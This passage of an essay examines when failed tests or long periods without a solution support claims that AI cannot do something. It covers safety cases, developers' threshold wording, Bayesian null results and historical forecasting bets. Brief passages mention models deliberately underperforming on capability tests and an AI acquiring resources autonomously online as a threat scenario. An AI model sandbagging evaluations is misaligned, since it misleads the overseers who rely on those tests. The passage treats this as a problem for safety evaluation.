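The Apple researchers could report the failures they found and leave the explanation open, but a developer who wants to release a model because it is too weak to be dangerous can't. The developer may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could build one. It calls an argument that the system lacks the abilities needed to cause such harm an "inability argument", which has six premises.

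1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, has identified the strategies that users or the AI could follow if nobody restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed safer "proxy tasks", such that a system that can't do them can't carry out the strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do these tasks.
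5. The system will remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI itself.

Only the third premise is a test result. The others are needed to conclude from the model's failure that it cannot do the task, and each of them can be false even if the test result is correct.

The second premise requires that any model able to cause the harm could also do the proxy task. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the harm is an AI supporting itself on the internet until it has built up substantial resources, and the proxy task is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a site where people earn money for small jobs. A model that fails this task might still earn money elsewhere, so the failure is informative only if every workable strategy needs a skill that the task measures.

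For the fourth premise, Clymer and colleagues prefer fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which people do the task and the developer trains the model on their examples. If the model still fails, they regard that as strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. But it might have failed because the examples were too few or too similar. Rewarding the model for success is a weaker check, since it can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. More advanced models might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which would make a failure misleading.

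Under Harding and Sharadin's convention, success after fine-tuning wouldn't refute the claim that the original model cannot do a task, but a safety case needs a wider claim. If users can fine-tune the model or thieves can copy it, the claim must cover anything that someone could make from it at reasonable cost. The fifth premise extends the claim into the future, when users will have found better prompts and software. A developer can watch for such advances and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only while the developer controls all the copies.

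The sixth premise may be the hardest to defend, because users have years to find strategies that a red team has only weeks to look for. Clymer and colleagues accept that the team will miss some, so they ask the developer to show a safety margin wide enough that a missed strategy or a modest improvement wouldn't matter.

A safety case aims to show that the probability of harm is below some acceptable level, not that harm is impossible. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example. That would be hard to show by repeated testing alone. A model would have to fail one fixed task about 3,000 times in a row to bound its success rate on that task at 0.1 per cent, and the other five premises would still need support.

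Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic than Barnett and Thiergart about what a failure can show, and the case of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, suggests they are right. Nobody has tried every prompt on GPT-2, but it fails at so many easier things that a hidden ability to cause a catastrophe is very unlikely. This reasoning becomes weaker as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working long before AI can do half of all cognitive work. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards contain the model or that its behaviour is trustworthy.

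### "Cannot rule out" and "does not reach"

By 2026, leading developers were in this position for some dangerous abilities, and they had changed their wording to reflect it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, defines the levels High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. Either ability is enough, so one demonstration can establish the level, but ruling it out requires showing that the model has neither.

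In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" that level. By the time OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI said it believed Astra "meets" the threshold.

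In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In the system card, its published account of the models' tests and risks, OpenAI determined that Sol "does not reach" the High level for AI self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Wording | Model and level | Date in 2026 | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot rule out" | Astra, Critical for cybersecurity | August 7 | Nothing that Astra later does or fails to do |
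| "may meet" | Astra, Critical for cybersecurity | August 18 | Nothing that Astra later does or fails to do |
| "meets" | Astra, Critical for cybersecurity | September 1 | A finding that the demonstrations were faulty |
| "does not reach" | GPT-6.2 Sol, High for AI self-improvement | November 17 | One demonstration of the ability |

"Cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence rather than the model's abilities. OpenAI's August 7 statement would still have been true if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI still acted on it, tightening its security and pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks an ability, which is sensible when failing a test is weak evidence for that claim and a mistake would do serious harm.

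"Does not reach" is an impossibility claim about a single model, and it sounds more certain than any test can justify. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI's tests found no sign of the ability and that OpenAI considers them thorough enough to act on. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon comes closer to this wording. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes in the report's summary that it cannot rule out that the model reaches several thresholds.

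People with much the same evidence can also disagree about a negative verdict. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons or its second threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the first judgement but rejected the second. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considered reasonably close in ability. He argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic couldn't be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the autonomy threshold.

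### What makes a null result informative

How strongly a failure supports the claim that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the tester was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. If the tester's methods would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50 to 9 per cent. If they would reveal it only one time in five, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. Nobody can measure this detection rate directly, which is what Barnett and Thiergart mean when they object that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. But testers can often tell whether the rate was high or low. It is low if they tried one prompt with no tools, and higher if several skilled teams spent weeks on the problem and trained the model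 on examples.

Testers also have to deal with refusals when eliciting a model's abilities, because a model that declines a request may still be able to fulfil it. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave outside testers several variants of the same model, including one without biological safeguards. On one set of requests, an early variant rarely refused, and an updated one refused every time. Someone who counted refusals as failures would have concluded that the updated variant had lost the ability. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, much less time than users will have.

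Results on easier versions of a task show how far a model is from success. If a model fails the full task fifty times but completes most of its parts, a slightly better prompt might be enough for it to succeed. If it also fails the simplest parts, those fifty failures are much stronger evidence of inability. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring the margin of safety this way, ideally on a continuous scale. The scale also needs a threshold for danger, so that readers can tell how close a score comes to it. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises with Mythos 5.2, none of the expert teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

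Near misses are also the best tasks to test again. Willison (2024) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who suggests that people and organizations keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that their own experiments show AI definitely can't do but can almost do, and retry the whole list whenever a model is updated. Mollick's example in July 2024 was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. The name "impossibility list" is misleading, because the list contains the tasks most likely to become possible soon, and each entry records only the result of the last test.

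How often developers should retest a model depends on how quickly it could go from nearly passing a test to passing it. In their safety policies, developers often assume that a model will show weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones, leaving time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, and that a single improvement in training or elicitation could produce both abilities at once. Testing more often helps if the gap is short, but not if both abilities appear together, so a developer who relies on a margin of safety also needs evidence that abilities in that field have improved gradually.

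## How far years without a solution support a claim of impossibility

When a challenge has been open for years, the years count as evidence of impossibility only to the extent that someone would probably have solved it by now if a solution existed. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, at the start, that the challenge is impossible for any machine, and let *S* be the chance that a solvable challenge would still be open after *t* years. An impossible challenge is certain to be open, which accounts for a probability of *p*. A solvable one may also be open because nobody has managed it yet, which accounts for (1 − *p*)*S*. The probability that an open challenge is impossible is the first amount as a share of the total:

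*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*).

*S* depends on the solution rate, the chance per year that someone solves a solvable challenge that is still open. If the rate is a constant λ, then *S* = e^(−λ*t*). Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the challenge has been open for 20 years. With a solution rate of 0.1 a year, *S* is about 0.135, and the probability of impossibility is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135), or about 0.45. With a rate of 0.01 a year, *S* is about 0.82 and the probability is about 0.12.

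| Years open | Probability of impossibility, rate 0.1 | Probability of impossibility, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 100 | Over 0.99 | 0.23 |

Only the product of rate and time matters, so a century at a rate of 0.01 gives the same support as ten years at 0.1. Years of failure can support an impossibility claim very strongly but can't verify it, because *S* never reaches 0 and so the probability never reaches 1.

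In practice nobody knows the rate at which a solution would arrive if one were possible. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to impossibility, 0.45 to a rate of 0.1 per year and 0.45 to a rate of 0.01 per year. After 20 years without a solution, the probability of impossibility has risen to about 0.19, that of the fast rate has fallen to about 0.12, and that of the slow rate has risen to about 0.70. Most of the probability lost by the fast rate has gone to the slow rate, under which the problem is hard but solvable.

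### Absence of evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the popular scientific slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out Sober's reasoning. It relies on the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In Sober's example, an expedition searches for the fossil of a form intermediate between two species. It is more likely to find one if the form existed than if it didn't. Since the chances of finding and not finding a fossil add up to 1, it is less likely to find nothing if the form existed. Any search that could support a hypothesis by succeeding must therefore count against it, at least slightly, by failing. Sober took the slogan to mean that absence of evidence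 is usually only very weak evidence of absence.

The probability of seeing no solution to an AI challenge is 1 if the challenge is impossible and *S* if it is solvable. Twenty years without a solution therefore favour impossibility by about 7.4 to 1 if the solution rate is 0.1 per year, and by about 1.2 to 1 if it is 0.01 per year.

Strevens proposed a different reading of the slogan: absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence. He calls a likelihood objective to the extent that scientists agree on its value. The chance that an expedition would miss a form that existed depends on where the animals lived, how their remains might have fossilized and where the fossils ended up, and scientists disagree about all of these. They agree that finding nothing counts against the form's existence, but not on how much, so they can't tell whether the form never existed or the expedition didn't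 look hard enough. But the probability of finding a fossil of a form that never existed is zero, so a find is overwhelming evidence for anyone who thought a find was possible at all.

The same contrast applies to machines. If no machine can do X, a genuine demonstration has zero probability, so a demonstration refutes the claim regardless of the solution rate people had assumed. But how strongly many years without a demonstration support the claim depends on *S*, so people with different estimates of *S* will disagree about the strength of that evidence.

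Strevens attributes to statisticians the view that science should officially ignore subjective evidence of this kind. In *Modeling scientific evidence*, Forber (2010) argued against Sober that the law of likelihood fails as an account of objective evidence because likelihoods are so hard to specify. Ignoring the evidence seems too strict for someone deciding whether to fund another attempt. Strevens treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and people can make *S* less subjective by measuring how often similar challenges are solved.

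Two recent benchmarks measure how often AI models solve research problems. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average solve rate, 14.0 per cent, while the full-size open models solved between 5.5 and 6.7 per cent. On Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős problems, Astra scored 3 per cent. If an attempt on a solvable problem has a 14 per cent chance of success, one failure raises the probability that the problem is impossible from 0.10 to about 0.114. If the chance is 3 per cent, the probability rises to about 0.103.

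The two figures differ partly because the researchers chose and graded problems differently. Li and colleagues wanted problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to check, and judged the answers, whereas Bloom looked for hard and interesting problems and required formal proofs. Applying these rates to a new problem is still partly subjective, because someone has to decide which set the problem resembles more.

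### A letter and eight drawers

A constant solution rate is only one model of a fruitless search. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analysed another. Someone is looking for a letter that is in a desk with probability 0.8 and otherwise somewhere else. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, which the person opens one at a time. If *L*₀ is the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, then after *i* empty drawers out of *n*:

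- the probability that it is in the desk is (*n* − *i*)*L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀)
- the probability that it is in the next drawer is *L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀).

One student got the right numbers without these formulas by treating "somewhere else" as two extra drawers. That makes ten equally likely places. After seven empty drawers, three places are left, and only one of them is in the desk.

Falk and colleagues also considered a forgetful searcher who may open the same drawer again. The last two columns of the table apply to this searcher.

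| Empty drawers opened | In the desk | In the next drawer | In the desk (forgetful) | In the next drawer (forgetful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.076 |

For the systematic searcher, the probability of finding the letter at all falls from 0.80 to 0.33, while the probability of finding it in the next drawer rises from 0.10 to 0.33. Each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is not in any of the drawers, but also leaves fewer places where it could be. For the forgetful searcher, both probabilities fall.

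A challenge with a constant solution rate behaves like the forgetful search, which keeps no record of failed attempts. If the initial probability of impossibility, *p*, is 0.1 and the solution rate is 0.1 per year, the chance of a solution in the coming year falls from 8.6 per cent at the start to 5.2 per cent after 20 years without one. Someone who says a breakthrough must be due because it has taken so long is assuming a systematic search, in which each failure permanently eliminates a possibility.

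Some challenges fit that description. If a mathematician knows that a counterexample must be below a certain number, a computer can check every candidate, and each failure makes the next candidate more likely to be the right one. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) includes a similar model of AGI, in which the drawers are amounts of computing. Davidson took 20 tenfold increases, starting from roughly the computation a human brain does in two weeks and ending with an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems throughout evolution. He gave each increase a 4 per cent chance of producing AGI, which left a 20 per cent chance that AGI needs more computing than evolution used. If ten increases passed without AGI, the chance for the next would rise to 6.7 per cent, while the chance of AGI anywhere in the range would fall from 80 to 67 per cent.

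This depends on knowing roughly where the range ends. For most challenges, nobody has a list of all the approaches that might work, and new ones keep appearing. Researchers can also look at the right approach and miss what it offers, as Minsky and Papert did with many-layered networks. Falk and colleagues mention such imperfect search as an extension of their model. Imperfect search makes an empty drawer weaker evidence, just as poor elicitation weakens the evidence from a failed test.

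### How people judge "not yet" and "never"

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus, to 61 university and high-school students. Each student answered one question about overall hope and one about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Thirty-five students recognized that overall hope falls, and 27 that short-term hope rises, but only 12 recognized both. None of the students asked for numbers got all three probabilities in a question right.

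About two thirds of the answers assumed that one of the probabilities stays the same throughout. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues thought introductory statistics might be partly responsible. Students learn that a run of heads doesn't change the probability of heads on the next toss, and some of them apply the lesson to drawers. Finding a drawer empty does change the probabilities, because the letter stays where it is. People who say that decades of failure are irrelevant to whether a machine can do X make a similar mistake, unless they have a reason to think *S* is still close to 1.

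The researchers then drew the two extra drawers as part of the desk and described them as locked. Eighteen of 54 students answered correctly, and in a later survey of 109 students, 44 per cent were right about overall hope and 67 per cent about the next drawer. The picture helped some students with the desk problem, but nobody in either group could then apply the general method to the bus problem.

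People do better when the task is to choose between the two explanations. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments on whether people think an event that hasn't happened is yet to happen or never happens. The experiments varied how surprising the absence was. Participants' judgements were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which a less probable absence is stronger evidence for "never". Together the two studies suggest that people have a reasonable sense of when an absence is evidence but are poor at calculating how strong that evidence is. Neither study concerned technology.

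### Decades without AGI

In 2011 the writer Gwern Branwen applied the hope function to AI. He supposed that AI was 90 per cent likely to be possible and that, if so, it was equally likely to arrive at any time between 2000 and 2100. Eleven years without AI had lowered the 90 per cent only to 89. If AI still had not arrived, the probability would fall to about 82 per cent by 2050, 47 by 2090 and 8 by 2099. It would reach zero in 2100 because the model excludes any later arrival, so the calculation applies to the claim that AI will arrive by 2100.

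The effect of years without AI depends on how a forecaster spreads the probability of its arrival over time, as well as on the length of the period. Gwern also tried a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. If AI had still not arrived by 2070, the probability that it was possible would be about 17 per cent under that curve, compared with 73 per cent under the even spread. The absence of AI is stronger evidence against its possibility when the forecaster expected it within a narrow period that has since passed.

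The online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes a simpler model that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published in 2012. They imagined tossing a coin every year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. One side of the coin meant that AI would arrive that year. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be about 0.3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 57 per cent. The record was therefore strong evidence against the higher rate, but it hardly helped to distinguish a wait of 200 years from one of two million.

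Davidson's March 2021 report is the most detailed calculation of this kind. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. Before counting any sunrises, he treated every chance of a sunrise between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for tomorrow. Davidson replaced sunrises with years without AGI. After 64 such years, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

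Davidson thought these figures were far too high, because the rule gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The rule's answers also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91 to 99 per cent.

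He replaced the 50 per cent with a first-year probability based on other ambitious technologies, with a central figure of 1 in 300. With his preferred settings, 64 years of failure lowered the chance for the next year only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4 per cent. When he combined this with versions that measured effort in researchers or computing, his central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

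He also ran the calculation with an initial probability of 20 per cent that AGI is impossible, using the formula at the start of the section with *S* taken from his model.

| Chance of AGI in the first year, if possible | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% | 7.9% |
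| 1 in 20 | 52% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 5.9% |

The failures raise the probability of impossibility most for people who expected quick success. With Laplace's first-year chance of 1 in 2, that probability would be 94 per cent. Once the first-year chance is above about 1 in 50, raising it further lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, because the failures are then such strong evidence of impossibility.

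Davidson thought the increases in the bottom rows were implausibly large and took this as a reason to reject first-year chances above 1 in 20. That is fair if such chances were never sensible. But a researcher who in 1956 expected AGI within ten years can't later withdraw that expectation just because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion.

Both calculations are now out of date. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems were to AGI or how fast they were improving, which current forecasts mostly rely on. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported more cautious forecasts. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, expected it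 around 2050. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but neither forecast implies that the long wait since 1956 is strong evidence that AGI is impossible.

### A solution rate that rises

The calculations so far have mostly held the solution rate constant or let it fall as failures accumulate, but it can also rise quickly, as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4. This is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, with research-level problems that can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent.

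GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the only problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

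The rise from 5 to 13 per cent means that about 8 per cent of the remaining unsolved problems were solved. The equivalent share was about 29 per cent for the rise from 13 to 38, and about 96 per cent for the rise from 38 to 97.6. These figures are rough because each score belongs to a single model and the problem set changed before the last step. Someone who had used the rate from the first step to predict the last would have badly underestimated it.

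A problem with a wrong official answer can stay "unsolved" however good the models become, so the lack of a solution is no evidence of impossibility. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. OpenAI's involvement may also complicate the results, because it funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing. This doesn't seem to explain the progress up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't.

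When the solution rate changes over time, one adds the yearly rates instead of multiplying a single rate by the number of years. Suppose a challenge had a solution rate of 0.01 for 19 years and 0.5 in the twentieth. The total is 0.69, and the last year contributes almost three quarters of it. With *p* at 0.1, the probability of impossibility is then about 0.18. If the challenge remains unsolved for two more years at the higher rate, the probability rises to about 0.38. Years in which machines had almost no chance of success therefore provide almost no evidence of impossibility. This is a more exact form of Turing's complaint about judging all machines by the early ones.

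A problem's age can overstate how long AI has failed to solve it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists the oldest problems that researchers have reported resolving with substantial use of AI. The first entry, the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, dates from 1913, but Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so it was open for only 35 years. Many Erdős problems have been open for decades, but Epoch AI says they were recognized as a possible testing ground for AI only in early 2025.

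Recent attempts may also be less thorough than they look. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) found that models tend to give up on open problems before making substantive progress. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August 2026 that the company hadn't spent much on each of the major problems it had failed to solve (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Strevens excluded expeditions that never completed their digging plan from his discussion of absent evidence, and an attempt that a model abandons early is more like one of those than a finished search.

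More attempts with the same model may add little. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with a web search tool, solved 14 that no other model did. Repeated failures by one model therefore can't replace years of attempts with new models and tools as evidence of impossibility.

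### An Erdős problem that is still open

Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős problems were all open in August 2026. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them. Someone might claim that no human or machine will ever settle a particular one of the remaining 51. The claim could be true if the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove the conjecture, or if every proof is too long for anyone to find.

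*OEIS Open* (2026) points out that when a benchmark task is to produce a mathematical object with a certain property, the task is unsolvable if no such object exists. It would then stay unsolved forever, regardless of the abilities of machines. The Erdős benchmark avoids this problem by accepting a disproof as well as a proof.

Suppose each of the 68 problems had a 10 per cent chance of being impossible. On average, 6.8 would be impossible and 61.2 solvable. Seventeen of the solvable ones have been solved, which leaves 44.2, so *S* is about 44.2/61.2, or 0.72. The formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.72), which is about 0.13. The lack of a solution so far has therefore raised the probability that a problem is impossible by only three percentage points. The increase would be smaller still for the claim that no machine will settle the problem first, because people may have found some of the 17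 solutions.

A longer period without a solution would be much harder to interpret. If the solution rate for solvable problems stayed the same, a problem still open three years after the benchmark began would have about an 85 per cent chance of being impossible. But many of the 17 solutions came in one large release, and the problems solved first were probably easier than the rest. If the solution rate for the others is only 0.1 a year from now on, that chance would be about 17 per cent. Two people who accept the same record and the same starting probability could therefore reach either figure, depending on the rate they assume. This is the disagreement over *S* that Strevens described.

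### Whether *p* can be more than zero

Popper would have objected to these calculations because he thought *p* is zero. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that every universal law has zero probability in an infinite universe. One version of the argument divides "No machine will ever do X" into a separate claim for each year. If each claim has the same probability *r*, which is less than 1, and the years are independent, then the probability that all of them hold for *n* years is *r*ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, even if *r* is 0.999. If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for every value of *S*, and no record of failure could support the claim.

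The usual Bayesian reply is that the years aren't independent. If they were, a thousand years of failure wouldn't change the chance of success next year, so assuming independence rules out learning from experience from the start. Someone who starts with a probability *p* of 0.1 that the problem is impossible, and a yearly solution rate of 0.1 if it is solvable, gives *n* years of failure a probability of 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.1*n*), which approaches 0.1 rather than zero.

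Dropping the assumption of independence isn't quite enough to give impossibility a nonzero probability, as Laplace's rule shows. Under that rule, each year of failure lowers the probability of success the next year, but the probability of *N* years without success is 1/(*N* + 1), which still approaches zero as *N* grows. This is because the rule spreads probability evenly over all success rates between 0 and 1, so a rate of exactly zero gets none. Davidson noted that his own priors likewise implied that AGI would come eventually if research inputs kept growing, so he had to set aside a separate probability for impossibility. A universal claim starts at zero probability only if the chosen prior puts it there, and the logic of universal claims doesn't require such a prior.

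Anyone who gives "No machine will ever do X" a probability of zero must be certain that some machine will one day do X. Popper's argument applies equally to every universal law, including the law that no signal travels faster than light, so the same person must also be certain that some signal will one day break that law. Popper didn't want scientists to bet on such things, because he denied that they should aim for probable theories. But someone making a decision needs a probability, and certainty that every law of physics will fail is a poor guide to decisions.

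Defenders of Popper can answer that Bayesians have no objective way to choose *p*. Counting how often similar claims have held up might help, but many of those claims are also unsettled. After 20 years at a solution rate of 0.1, a starting probability of 0.001 rises to only about 0.007, while one of 0.5 rises to 0.88. But if two people agree on the solution rate, the 20 years multiply each person's odds of impossibility by 7.4, so they can agree on how much evidence those years added while disagreeing about whether the challenge is impossible.

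## Wagers and predictions with a closing date

People who disagree about how soon a machine will do X can agree on a date and wait. If no machine has done X by then, the prediction that none would is confirmed, but someone who accepts this may still expect a machine to do X a year later. To bet, both sides also have to decide in advance who will judge, what the machine has to do and how well.

| Bet | Judge | Task | Threshold | Closing date |
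|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player David Levy against AI researchers (1968) | The rules of chess | A match against Levy | Win the match | August 1978 |
| Inventor Ray Kurzweil against software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor (2002) | Three people chosen by a committee | Pass for human in two-hour chats | Fool two of the three judges and rank at least level with two of three real people | End of 2029 |
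| Blogger Scott Alexander against a reader (2022) | The bettors, or the writer Gwern Branwen if they disagreed | Draw five scenes described in advance | Three scenes right in every detail, with ten tries at each | June 1, 2025 |
| Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus against policy researcher Miles Brundage (2024) | A panel that both accept | Ten tasks, from following a film to making scientific discoveries | Eight of the ten | End of 2027 |

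### David Levy's chess bet

In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that within ten years a computer program would be able to beat Levy. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, describe how Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy took half of the bet, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half. Other researchers joined later and raised the total to £1,250.

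Until 1977, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He beat three programs before meeting the strongest, Chess 4.7, in Toronto in August and September 1978. He led 3½ to 1½ after five of the six planned games. The program's team forfeited the last one, as *The history of computer chess part 5* recounts, so some sources give the score as 4½ to 1½.

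Levy would have lost the bet if it had covered any single game at any speed. Chess 4.7 won the fourth game, and an earlier version had already beaten him at blitz, a very fast form of chess.

Levy then offered $1,000 to the first program that beat him, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. In December 1989 the program Deep Thought won the money by beating him 4–0 in London. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* notes that he hadn't competed seriously for more than ten years and made many blunders, although the betting before the match had strongly favoured him.

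The claim that no program would beat Levy in a match by August 1978 is still true, but Deep Thought's later win against him refuted the claim that no program ever would. That win doesn't show that Deep Thought would have beaten the Levy of 1978, because his play had got worse since then. But Deep Thought had also beaten stronger players, including the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

Larsen's defeat refuted another prediction with a deadline. When an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Larsen lost to Deep Thought ten months later, according to an account by the machine's designers.

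### What Levy's win was evidence for

Suppose that in 1968 someone considered three possibilities: a program would beat Levy within ten years, in about twenty years, or never. Levy's win in 1978 ruled out the first. He would have won under either of the other two, so the result gave no reason to prefer "never" to "in about twenty years". When a prediction that AI won't do something by a certain date comes true, it supports a slower pace of progress than the optimists expected. It makes impossibility more probable only by eliminating one of the alternatives, and it makes every slower forecast more probable in the same way.

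Levy wrote that his 1968 assessment had been correct, but that Chess 4.7 was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" when he made the bet. The match verified his dated claim, but the program's strength in the games was evidence against the undated one.

In 1973, before he had seen programs of that strength, Levy made predictions that went well beyond the bet. Citing more than two decades without conceptual progress, he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. He was right about the ten years, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Levy had changed his mind long before then. In an *Omni* interview reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer champion "Nonsense", but that he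 was now sure there would be one.

### Herbert Simon's ten years

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake about chess. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".

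The chess prediction failed when 1967 ended without a computer champion. It was thirty years too early, but the undated prediction that a computer would one day beat the world champion turned out to be true, so anyone who had concluded in 1967 that computers would never play championship chess would have been wrong. Marsland and Schaeffer (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, blamed the failure of a similar ten-year prediction from 1958 on researchers who had grossly underestimated how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model.

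The music prediction had a date, but it is harder to judge because Simon didn't say which critics had to accept the music or how many.

A closing date can also be too distant to be useful. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article in which McCarthy, by then more cautious, said that the conceptual breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years". This could be shown to be wrong only if the breakthroughs came before 1982 or had not come by 2477.

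### The Turing test by 2029

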